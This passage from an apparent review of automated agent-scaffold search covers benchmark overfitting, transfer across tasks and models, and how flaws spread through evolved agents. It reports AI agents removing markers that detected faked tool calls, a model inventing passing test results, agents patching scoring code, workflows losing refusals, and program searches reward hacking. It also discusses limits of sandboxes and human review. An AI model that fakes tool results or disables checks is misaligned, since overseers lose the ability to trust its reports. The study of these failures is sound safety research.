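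With 34 tasks and two runs per model, this test could easily have missed a gain of a few points. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also limited the search to five rounds and switched off a component that fetches ready-made scaffolds from outside. Still, their result shows that a higher score on the search tasks does not guarantee a higher score on similar new ones.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to find out where such gains come from. They compare the starting scaffold $H_0$ and the final scaffold $\hat H$ with two further versions. $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the starting scaffold with as much computation per task as the final one uses, for example ten attempts and a majority vote. $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$ is the final scaffold without any shortcuts that work only on the benchmark. An AI agent looks for these shortcuts and a person checks its proposals. If $S$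 is the score, the total gain splits into three parts:

$$S(\hat H)-S(H_0)=\underbrace{S(\hat H)-S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}})-S(H_0)}_{\text{extra computation}}+\underbrace{S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})-S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

Ding and colleagues applied this analysis to three search systems, eleven models and four benchmarks. In the 21 combinations with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The remaining 32% is an upper limit on real improvement, because the audit may miss some shortcuts. On SWE-bench, most of the gain was in this remainder, but two scaffolds whose entire gain was in it still scored lower than the starting scaffold on new tasks.

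Testing on new tasks can miss overfitting if those tasks share a flaw with the ones used in the search. LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions about advanced mathematics, often includes an option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 questions used in the search and was right every time. All three search systems found the pattern. With one of the resulting scaffolds, a small Qwen model correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained this option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't. Much of its overall score of 60%, which could be mistaken for successful transfer, came from picking this option rather than from solving the mathematics.

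In ALFWorld, a household game played in text, the search produced a 503-line program with a table of where objects are usually found and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. The program solved every game used in the search without calling the language model. Such scaffolds also did very well on test games, including types of task that had been kept out of the search. Ding and colleagues suspect that Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the scaffolds, already knew the benchmark. The program might be useful to someone who only wants to play ALFWorld, but its score doesn't measure how well the scaffold helps a model.

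A common precaution is to choose the winning scaffold on a separate validation set. With one search system, this raised the average score on new tasks by about 8 points on ALFWorld and SWE-bench, but by less than a point on LiveMath. It raised scores in 10 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark and lowered them in the other 6.

### Other kinds of task

Hu and colleagues took the three best agents that Meta Agent Search had found on the MGSM mathematics benchmark and tested them on other benchmarks. GSM8K and GSM-Hard also contain word problems, so they test transfer within mathematics. The multi-task and reading benchmarks are less similar to MGSM. The table compares the transferred agents with the best hand-designed agent and, where available, with an agent found by searching on the target benchmark.

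| Agent | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | Multi-task | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed agent | 43.6 | 18.0 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Three agents found on MGSM | 64.5–69.5 | 27.6–31.2 | 62.4–67.0 | 70.4–71.9 |
| Agent found on the target benchmark | – | – | 69.6 | 79.4 |

The large gains within mathematics are well outside the margin of error. In reading, the best transferred agent kept a little under half of the advantage a dedicated search achieved. On multi-task questions, two of the three transferred agents scored slightly lower than the best hand-designed agent, and all the differences are within the margin of error, although the paper reports that the transferred agents beat the hand-designed ones in every domain. None of these comparisons gives the hand-designed agents the same number of model calls, so extra attempts may explain part of the transfer.

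Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM's agents across benchmarks and across models. For the tests on the other benchmark, the model listed in the table is inferred from the starting score.

| Agent found on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
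| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent from the SWE-bench search solved only four fewer Polyglot tasks than the agent from the search on Polyglot itself. This is good evidence of transfer, especially as the model apparently changed along with the benchmark. The Polyglot agent's gain on SWE-bench was 4.5 points on 200 tasks, which could be chance. In a separate experiment, a search that used only Polyglot's Python tasks produced an agent that did about as well in the other languages as one from a search on all the languages.

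### Other models

The SWE-bench agent gained 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than with the model used in the search. The Polyglot agent, run with either Claude model, solved only about three more of the 225 tasks than the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues present both results as signs that the improvements work across models, but the Polyglot figures hardly support this.

One explanation is that a new scaffold helps a model more when the starting scaffold was limiting it more. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the bare scaffold but was well ahead in the DGM's scaffold. The bare scaffold's crude tools had apparently kept it from using its greater ability. On Polyglot, where agents mostly write one file from scratch, both Claude models already solved about a third of the tasks with the bare scaffold. o3-mini solved less than half as many, so a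 new scaffold had more room to improve its results.

The explanation doesn't account for the Polyglot agent's small gain on SWE-bench. That agent also has string replacement and partial viewing, which seemed to help a great deal on SWE-bench. Perhaps other parts of it suit only o3-mini or only Polyglot. Adding its features to the starting agent one at a time, with each model, would show which ones carry over.

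Hu and colleagues had seen a similar dependence on the model with their visual puzzles. The three best agents had nearly the same scores with GPT-3.5, for which the search had designed them, but not with other models:

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed agent | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
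| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

Of the three agents, the one with the elaborate panel of critics did best with GPT-3.5 but worst with every other model. The agent with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement did best with those other models. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was bad at judging its own answers and needed the extra critics, while better models did not. The experiment used the same puzzles throughout, so it tests transfer to new models but not to new tasks.

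### When the diagnosing model sees the hidden tests

The DGM's transfer results also bear on a possible leak from the benchmark's private tests. When o1 diagnoses a failed task, the record it reads includes these tests. The agent never sees them, but it receives o1's proposal and implements it in its own code. The search then scores the child agent on tasks that can include the one o1 diagnosed.

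Suppose a private test checks that a login function makes no database query when the username is missing. The proposal might tell the agent to return early whenever a required argument is empty. This gives away the answer to that task, even though it sounds like general advice. A more obvious leak would be a rule in the agent's prompt that contains the exact function name or error message a test expects.

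Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could easily score well by hard-coding the solutions. They reduce this risk by prompting o1 for an improvement that isn't specific to any repository or issue. They also report that they inspected the logs and code changes by hand and saw no sign of memorised tests, and that the improvements often carry over to other tasks and models.

The results with other models on SWE-bench don't help show whether leaked answers explain the gain, because they use the same tasks, and a leaked answer in the scaffold would help any model. The Polyglot result is better evidence, since answers to SWE-bench tasks are useless there. It makes leaks very unlikely to explain most of the gain, but they could still account for a few points of the 50% score. Each of the 80 iterations diagnosed one failed task, so o1 can have seen the tests for at most 80 of the 200 tasks.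 Comparing the agent's gains on those tasks with its gains on the rest would directly check whether leaks contributed.

### Accepting changes only on hidden scores

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of score more strictly. Its system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that improves programs, such as code for training a machine learning model. While the agent works on a task, it sees only a public score. It then submits one solution, which the search scores on private data that the agent never sees. An agent's grade is its average private score over all the tasks.

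AIDE² accepts a rewrite only if it gets a higher grade than the current best agent. Every agent has the same dollar budget per task, so a rewrite can't win just by spending more. Unlike the DGM, AIDE² always edits the best agent so far, though the model that writes the edits can read about earlier attempts.

In eight days, the search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a search that relied on that score might have accepted them.

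Selection bias remains even when the data is hidden from the agents, because the search still picks the highest of many noisy private grades. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, and the accepted rewrites raised the grade by only 0.011 on average. They therefore tested the agents from steps 47 and 85 on four benchmarks that the search had not used: programming contests (ALE-Bench), machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench), research codebases (FML-Bench) and the core of a weather model (WeatherBench 2).

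| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0 | 0.262 |
| Step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7 | 0.798 |
| Step 85 (final) | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9 | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6 | 0.404 |

Both agents clearly beat the starting agent on three of the benchmarks. The weather result is less certain because it comes from three runs of a single task, and the starting agent's results on that task varied widely. The final agent beat the company's human-built agent by a wide margin on ALE-Bench. Its leads on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are within or close to the noise. The private grade kept rising between steps 47 and 85, but only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose with it.

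The gains may have carried over because neither of the main changes to the agent depends on a particular task. The starting agent put the code and output of every earlier attempt into each prompt. The final agent used a short summary instead, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left more of the budget for further attempts. It also switched between several strategies instead of always refining the best solution.

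### Whether stronger models still need elaborate scaffolds

Developers build much of a scaffold to compensate for a model's weaknesses, so better models may need less of it. McAteer argued in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (August 2026) that models keep absorbing the scaffold into their weights. Several recent results suggest the same.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a scaffold with only a shell tool already solved 68.2% of tasks, averaged across three 2026 models. Without access to test results, a five-round scaffold search ended at 67.4%, while letting the model choose among five independent solutions reached 72.3%. With test results, five rounds of scaffold search solved 79.0% of tasks, at least one of five independent attempts solved 82.0%, and repeatedly revising the solution solved 87.1%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining failures come from the model's reasoning,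 which new tools can't fix.

Ding and colleagues found that a search could improve little when Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote its own scaffold. The rewritten scaffold gained nothing on SWE-bench. It gained 6.9 points on a test of creative associations, but the starting scaffold gained 5.1 of those points when it could make as many model calls. The entire 48.6-point gain on LiveMath came from the shortcut.

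The results for AIDE² are more mixed. Srikanth and colleagues ran the starting and final agents with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, at $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, all three models did better with the final agent. Gemini 3 Flash, the model used in the search, scored 1858 with the final agent, higher than Fable 5's 1796 with the starting agent. Part of the advantage came from avoiding failed runs, since 48 runs of the starting agent ended when the prompt became too long. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, and Fable 5's was within the noise.

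The clearest recent gains come from unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must discover the rules and goal of a visual game by playing it, and its score depends on how efficiently it moves compared with people. Wang, Zhu and colleagues started from VISTA, a strong human-built scaffold, with its memory updates switched off. They compared agents that could only revise their play with agents that could also rewrite their memory, skills and tools, allowing 2,000 moves in each case. Over 25 games, rewriting the scaffold raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote tools for comparing successive screens and marking routes. On five longer simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the average gain was 6.4 points over Claude Code and 3.9 points over Codex, both commercial scaffolds.

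These agents adapted their scaffolds to each game while playing it, and nobody tested whether a scaffold built for one game helps in another. The experiments do show that strong models can still benefit from new scaffolds.

A game can also be too hard for a new scaffold to help. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrite its own scaffold for several text games, with the model's reasoning mode switched off during play. Scores rose by 15 to 39 points on four moderately difficult games. On NetHack, which was far beyond the model, the search achieved nothing. On two easier puzzle sets, the rewritten scaffolds scored 98% and 100% on puzzles kept out of the search, although the 98% is the best of the test scores, so it may include some luck.

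Scaffold search therefore seems to help most when a model can partly do a task but lacks something that code can provide, such as a memory of what it has tried. The set of such tasks changes with each new model. VISTA's developers already report perfect scores on all 25 ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5.0.

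## How unintended behaviour arises and is inherited

A scaffold moved to new tasks or a new model keeps all of its code, including parts nobody asked for. Researchers call several different things "unintended", and some are more worrying than others.

Some unintended behaviours are useful. Nobody specified that the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) should edit files by string replacement, but people who want a better coding agent would welcome it. Srikanth and colleagues report a stranger example from AIDE², their search over research agents. The scoring script for one task was faulty and crashed on all of its test cases if a single case failed. The final agent contains a small patch that prevents this. They point out that the search repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. However, the patch probably also raised the agent's own score on that task, and an agent that can change how a broken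 script behaves might also be able to weaken a sound one.

A search can also cause side effects that its score doesn't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B for 20 rounds on the short Python problems of HumanEval. They then gave the first and the best workflow requests for harmful programs from the safety benchmark RedCode-Gen. The first workflow, a single model call, refused 36.3% of the requests, while the best one refused 5.6%. The share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

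The best workflow looks harmless: it makes three separate attempts, and AFlow's Ensemble step picks one. In one case, Ensemble picked a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation. Repetition alone could explain most of the drop in refusals. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of requests and Ensemble always chose a program over a refusal, the workflow would refuse $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, of requests. The attempts were probably not independent, though, because the same model wrote all three with little randomness. A person who added this step by hand might well have caused the same problem. AFlow adopted it for its coding score, and the HumanEval problems gave no reason to check refusals.

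Side effects can also be good. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolved scaffolds for writing secure software. When it selected scaffolds only for producing code that worked, security also improved slightly.

The most worrying kind is behaviour that goes against explicit instructions. The DGM provides the best-documented case.

### The agent that removed the markers

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to fix a problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a conversation became very long, the model tended to write out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without calling the tool. In one log, it wrote that six Django tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained why they were so fast, although it had not run any tests.

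To detect faked tool calls, Zhang and colleagues had the scaffold insert markers into the log whenever it actually ran a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The agents were told not to change the markers and could not see the checking code while they modified themselves.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task it could earn up to one point for a log without invented tool use, and only then up to one more for using tools in every model call. The score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0. Three tasks are far too few to measure coding ability, but Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a model that invents results on one task will probably do so on others.

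The search ran for 150 iterations and produced two promising agents. One of them, agent 96, scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool calls to make invented calls easier for the scaffold to recognise. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the model's text when no tool had run. This does more to keep false results out of the text than to stop the model from inventing tool calls, but Zhang and colleagues count it as a partial solution.

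Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0. Its last edit had replaced the markers with ordinary field names, labelled a "structured format" in a code comment. The model could still invent tool results, but the checker no longer had any markers to find. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure.

The edit alone doesn't show whether the models were trying to defeat the checker. They may have been tidying up the log and ignored the instruction about the markers. The search would have rewarded the edit either way, so a hack can succeed without any intention to cheat.

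Agent 114 was only two modifications away from the starting agent, so this hack did not take a long series of small changes. If the agents are numbered in the order they appeared, the search had already produced more than a hundred others and must have gone back to an early variant to produce this one. A search that builds only on its latest or best agent would not normally do that.

Zhang and colleagues also found that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking code, but don't report how often it happened in either condition. Hiding the code didn't prevent the hacking. The markers were still part of the agent's own code, and the instruction to leave them alone may have signalled that the markers mattered.

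### How a trait passes from parent to child

Useful and harmful traits spread through the DGM's archive in the same way. A trait first appears in an edit. To enter the archive, the resulting child must run and be able to edit a codebase. Removing the markers or lowering the refusal rate affects neither ability, so a child with either change would pass this check. If the search later picks the child as a parent, the next agent starts as a copy of its code and keeps the trait unless an edit removes it.

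*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that safety features are under the same selection pressure as any other code that the agents can edit. If a safeguard lowers the score, selection favours versions without it, and if it has no effect on the score, nothing in the search preserves it.

The DGM's selection rule favours agents with higher scores, whether the scores come from real improvement or from a hack, so a hack can spread through the archive. Suppose an archive contains ten agents that each solve 40% of tasks and have no children. Each has a 10% chance of being the next parent. If one of them raises its score to 50% through a hack, without solving any more tasks, its weight rises from 0.269 to 0.5 and its chance rises to 17%. If it then has a working child with the same inflated score, its own weight halves, but together the two have a 24% chance of supplying the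 next parent.

A neutral trait doesn't change its carrier's score, but it can still become common if the carrier has many descendants for some other reason. Biologists call this genetic hitchhiking. A neutral mutation may lie close to a beneficial one on the same chromosome, so offspring usually inherit both, and the neutral one spreads too. Sexual reproduction can eventually separate them by mixing genes from two parents. In the DGM, each child has only one parent and copies its entire codebase, so two traits stay together until an edit removes one of them.

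Even a mildly harmful trait can spread this way. If a useful change adds ten points to an agent's score and a flaw in the same agent removes two, the score still rises from 40% to 48%, and the agent's weight rises by 67%.

AIDE² may contain a neutral trait of this kind. Its final agent has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored well by luck. The rule penalises each candidate, but the penalty doesn't change their order. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs and found that it had never affected the agent's choice. It may have survived because it was part of a rewrite that also included useful changes. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge they don't know which parts of the agent improve its performance and which, if any, are leftovers.

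The loss of refusals in AFlow spread differently. The Ensemble component seems to have caused both that loss and the gain in coding score, so removing it would probably lower the score. When Shao and colleagues kept Ensemble and instructed it to pay attention to safety, the refusal rate recovered only to 13.1%.

A trait that lowers the score becomes less common but doesn't disappear. In the archive of ten, an agent whose score falls from 40% to 20% still has about a 2% chance of being the next parent. Low-scoring agents stay eligible by design because they might lead to better ones, but the selection rule can't distinguish a promising idea from a damaging one when both score badly.

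The parent-selection rule excludes perfect scorers, so an agent that gets a perfect score by hacking can't become a parent. But an agent that reaches 99% by hacking gets 3.7 times the selection weight of an honest agent at 40%. The exclusion also doesn't protect a user who takes the top scorer, because an agent with a perfect score from hacking will be at the top of the list.

It is unclear how this rule worked in the marker experiment, where scores went up to 2 instead of 1. If Zhang and colleagues divided the scores by two, agent 96 could become a parent but agent 114 could not.

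### What researchers have measured over time

Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, a self-improving system could amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations. The marker experiment shows how such behaviour can begin, but not whether it is passed on. The AFlow experiment compared only the first and the best workflow, so it doesn't show when the refusals disappeared or whether later workflows inherited the change.

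Shao and colleagues come closer to measuring inheritance with an experiment on tools that agents write and then keep. Each of the 25 test cases has two tasks. The first is harmless, such as unpacking a compressed archive, and gives the agent a reason to write a tool. The second looks similar but is security-sensitive. For example, the new archive might contain a file path that points outside the intended folder to a system file.

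A language model judged that the eight models behaved unsafely in 56% to 76% of the cases. In 24% to 48%, the agent reused a tool that had been vulnerable from the start. In the other unsafe cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. A flaw can therefore pass from one task to the next. The experiment doesn't show that reuse made the agents less safe, though, because it didn't compare them with agents that had to write a new tool for the second task.

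An agent's memory can also carry unintended behaviour forward. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench tasks. With these strategies in its prompt and no change to the model's weights, the agent refused 54.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests, down from 99.4% without the strategies.

This was again a before-and-after comparison, but a second experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent through 100 interactions and tested it after every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the preceding ten rounds it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but the logs show how a single rewarded mistake can alter later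 behaviour without any further edits to the code.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) traced flaws through the family trees of the DGM, hyperagents and AFlow. They looked for edits that raise a score without improving ability, or that break a basic requirement such as keeping accurate records. In their example, two lines in a large, mostly harmless change overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0. Their definition doesn't depend on the model's intent, so it can also cover an honest programming mistake.

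They used the language model GPT-5.6 Luna to examine every change in the published runs, and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings still present in the final best agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
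| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In the DGM and hyperagents, some flaws from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agents, after 80 to 100 iterations. This is the most direct evidence that such searches inherit flaws. The flaws may have passed through fewer than 80 generations, because an iteration can extend any branch of the tree. The DGM's best SWE-bench agent, for example, is the result of only six changes.

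The percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Wang, Zhang and Shao tested the auditor by hiding pairs of flawed and harmless edits in real changes. It found 74.9% of the flawed edits but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a change with ten harmless edits would produce at least one false alarm 48% of the time. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, since the harmless edits in the test closely resembled the flawed ones. AFlow allows only one modification per round, so it has fewer opportunities for both real flaws and false alarms.

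The study also doesn't show that flawed agents had more descendants. At the DGM's average of 1.18 findings per iteration, six changes should produce about seven findings, but its final best agents had an average of 3.5. The comparison is rough because the average seems to include agents from other runs, but it provides no evidence that the flaws helped the winning lineages. Many of the flaws may have been neutral traits or small mistakes that nothing in the search removed.

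AIDE² provides evidence in the opposite direction. Srikanth and colleagues measured objective hacking in three agents from one lineage, using a type of task that was not part of the search. The agents wrote code for graphics processors and saw only how much faster it ran in isolation. Srikanth and colleagues then put the code into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained. They classified 55% of the starting agent's results as hacks, compared with 39% for the agent at step 47 and 32% for the final agent. The rate for the company's human-built agent was also 39%.

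The test had only 38 combinations of code and training program, so the drop amounts to about nine cases. If those cases were independent, it would be roughly twice its standard error. A plausible reason for the drop is that the search selected agents by their private scores, so tricks that worked only on the public score gained them little. The final agent's prompts also include a reminder that hidden data will decide the result and that robust solutions are better. Srikanth and colleagues never selected directly for less hacking, but their evaluation probably favoured it.

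### Does an archive make hacks more likely to last?

Objective hacking can also occur without an archive of scaffolds. *SpecBench* (2026) measured it in coding agents at each step of a search for a better solution. More search did not reliably remove the hacks, and the most severe cases often got worse.

An archive could make the problem worse by keeping flawed variants available. In the DGM, a lineage with a hidden flaw can go unused for 50 iterations and then become the basis for new agents. Meta Agent Search can also spread a flaw between lineages, because a new design can copy a faulty function from any earlier agent. Such copying makes the source of a flaw harder to find. Wang, Zhang and Shao could not reconstruct family trees for Meta Agent Search from the published records.

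Keeping only the best agent can make a hack permanent. Suppose a search that does this accepts an agent that solves 40% of tasks but scores 50% through a hack. Every later candidate is a modification of this agent. If one of them removes the hack and changes nothing else, its score drops to 40% and the search rejects it. To replace the hacked agent, a candidate without the hack would have to improve the share of tasks it actually solves by more than ten percentage points in a single step.

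In the DGM, the repaired child would enter the archive. Its weight would be 0.269, slightly more than the hacked parent's, which falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when it gets its first working child. The search could then continue from the repaired child or from any agent stored before the hack appeared. But the hacked agent would have the higher score, so the search could still return it at the end.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) provides some evidence on how these two effects balance out, although its search evolves programs instead of scaffolds. The programs had to pack 26 circles into a square and make the sum of the radii as large as possible, and the best earlier sums were about 2.635. In some runs, a second agent inspected every program and kept suspected hacks from becoming parents. With GPT-5.2-codex, it flagged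 an average of 7.8% of the programs in one setup and 16.6% in another, but with the weaker GPT-5.1-codex-mini it flagged none.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more often, though they compared only two models, with two runs for each setup. They also warn that one hacked program with a huge score could dominate parent selection and ruin the rest of the search. They didn't measure how often hacked programs became parents, but their results suggest that such a program doesn't always ruin the search. Without the inspector, GPT-5.2-codex produced programs with scores above ten billion, which are impossible for real packings, but the same runs also found valid packings that scored 2.63599, at least as good as the results with the inspector.

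The search kept five separate populations and chose 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring four fifths of the programs. This probably let it keep improving legitimate programs even when a hack had the highest score. The hacks were also easy to discard afterwards, because Ishibashi and colleagues knew that any score above 3 had to be false. It would be harder to notice that a coding agent had falsely scored 50% instead of 40%.

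No published experiment has compared how often hacks appear and survive with and without an archive of scaffolds. Running Zhang and colleagues' reduced versions of the DGM on the task with the markers would allow this comparison with relatively little compute, since each agent attempts only three problems.

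## What human review and automatic safety tests can catch

A flaw can keep spreading through an archive until somebody finds and removes it. The published searches mostly limited what a bad agent could do during the search, and did less to keep such agents from becoming parents of new agents.

### Safeguards in the published systems

Hu and colleagues ran the code from Meta Agent Search in containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer. They also inspected the code by hand and put warnings in the version they published. For the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), Zhang and colleagues used several safeguards:

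| Safeguard | What it limits | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with limited network access | Damage to the host computer and outside systems during the search | Flaws that matter only when someone runs the agent elsewhere |
| Time limit on each run | Endless loops and runaway costs | Harm that happens quickly |
| Monitoring of scores and code changes | Problems that an observer recognises | Problems that look like ordinary edits |
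| Record of every change and its parent | The work of tracing a known flaw or going back to an earlier version | Finding the flaw in the first place |

Ren and colleagues write that in practice a check, such as a set of unit tests or a safety test, decides whether a system adopts a change to its scaffold. The DGM's check tested only whether a new agent ran and could still edit code, and no person had to approve an agent before it became a parent. Zhang and colleagues monitored the runs and report no harmful or malicious behaviour. Monitoring lets people stop a search after they notice a problem, but an approval step would keep code nobody had read from passing to the next agent.

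### How many changes a person can read

The DGM produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, or just under six a day. The six changes behind the best SWE-bench agent take up about 14 pages of the paper's appendix. If the other changes were about as long, the whole run would fill about 190 pages, and one person could read the 13 or so pages produced each day. Only about 41 of the agents entered the archive and could become parents, so someone who reviewed only those would have had about three a day.

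A human approval step doesn't have to hold up the search, because the search can build on approved agents in the archive while another agent waits for review. A search that always continues from its newest version would have to wait.

If a careful reading takes 30 minutes and a reviewer can read for six hours a day, one person can review 12 changes a day. AIDE², the search over research agents, tried 99 rewrites in eight days, which would keep one reviewer busy full time. AgentDiscover, which searches for programs rather than scaffolds, illustrates a faster pace. In some experiments, Farahbakhsh and colleagues let each session submit up to 25 programs in up to eight hours. In another, four agents worked in parallel, each with up to eight programs per four-hour session. The table assumes that every session submitted its maximum number of programs and ran for its full time, so the last two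 rows are illustrations, not measured rates.

| Search | New variants per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| AIDE² | 12 | 1 |
| AgentDiscover, one agent | 75 | 6 |
| AgentDiscover, four agents | 192 | 16 |

A small team could therefore read a few dozen changes a day, but few research groups would hire sixteen people to read code. Reading every change may become uneconomical before a group needs that many readers. At $100 an hour, each reading costs $50. Testing a DGM agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, and reading all 80 changes would have added only $4,000 to a $22,000 run. But testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost $5, a tenth of the cost of reading its code.

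Reading everything is impractical for the largest program searches. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues mention FunSearch, which needed about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing items into bins. At the same reading speed, one person would need more than 300 years to review them all.

### Reading only the winner's lineage

Reviewers could instead wait until the search ends and read only the changes that led to the chosen agent, which is much less work. For the DGM's best SWE-bench agent, this would take about three hours. Together with the starting code, these changes account for all the code that a user would run. The agent that removed the markers for detecting faked tool calls has an even shorter lineage, and this kind of review could also have caught it.

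Reviewing only the winning agent comes too late to affect the search. By then, the other agents have also run their code, and only the sandbox has limited what they could do. They also stay in the archive, so someone who resumes the search or picks a cheaper agent than the winner may build on code that nobody has read. Reading each agent before it first becomes a parent would avoid this problem. It would take more work than reviewing only the winner, but less than reviewing every agent.

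The record of changes also allows rollback. If a reviewer finds a flaw in an early agent, the developers can remove that agent and all its descendants and continue from an earlier version. This could discard a lot of work if the flawed agent has many descendants, as the DGM's agent 24 did. Rollback also doesn't undo anything an agent has already done outside the sandbox. In Meta Agent Search, removing descendants might not be enough, because flaws can spread between lineages.

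### What a reader can see in the code

Hu and colleagues argue that searching in code improves safety because people can often read the resulting programs. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which describes the system SICA, also treats human observation as a key safeguard for systems that change only their scaffolds, but calls it clearly inadequate on its own for systems that also change their models' weights.

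Human review works well for short, self-contained changes. For example, a programmer could check the string replacement tool of the DGM's agent 24 in a few minutes. The change also came with five tests, which cover cases such as missing and repeated text.

The change that removed the markers was just as short, but a reader could see the problem only if they knew that a separate checker relied on the markers. As a lineage grows, a reader has more such connections to consider. Six changes form 15 pairs that might interact, while 80 changes would form 3,160. In most pairs, the changes don't affect each other, but a reader doesn't know in advance which pairs matter. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic too complex to understand.

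Some problems don't appear in the code. A reviewer could have approved every line of the AFlow workflow that lost most of its refusals, because the loss showed up only when researchers ran the workflow on harmful requests.

A problem can also be spread over several programs that look harmless on their own. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found an example in a task where programs had to prepare for a future workload without seeing it. Some programs printed their inputs, and the system returned this output to the agent as feedback. The evaluator used the same workloads every time, so later programs could contain the answers. The best score rose from 0.153 without the leaked answers to 0.201 with them. Printing inputs is a normal way to look for bugs, so someone who read only the earlier programs would have had little reason to object. Farahbakhsh and colleagues solved the problem by no longer showing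 the agent what its programs print during scoring.

### Searching for capability and safety together

Another approach is to measure safety automatically and let the score influence the search. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) starts from the same seven hand-designed agents as Meta Agent Search and scores each scaffold for capability, using a benchmark, and for safety. For the safety score, the scaffold answers 100 prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and a language model judges the replies using questions based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

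AgentBreeder keeps the two scores separate. It groups scaffolds with similar code, and only those on a group's Pareto front can become parents. These are the scaffolds for which no other scaffold in the group is better on one score without being worse on the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then modifies one parent or combines two. Each search ran for 20 generations with ten new scaffolds per generation.

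The table shows results on new questions, as percentages (F1 scores for reading). The starting scaffolds scored up to 40.8 on safety and between 85 and 87 on helpfulness. The margins of error for the capability and safety scores are mostly 4 to 6 points.

| Search | Scaffold | Capability | Best starting capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
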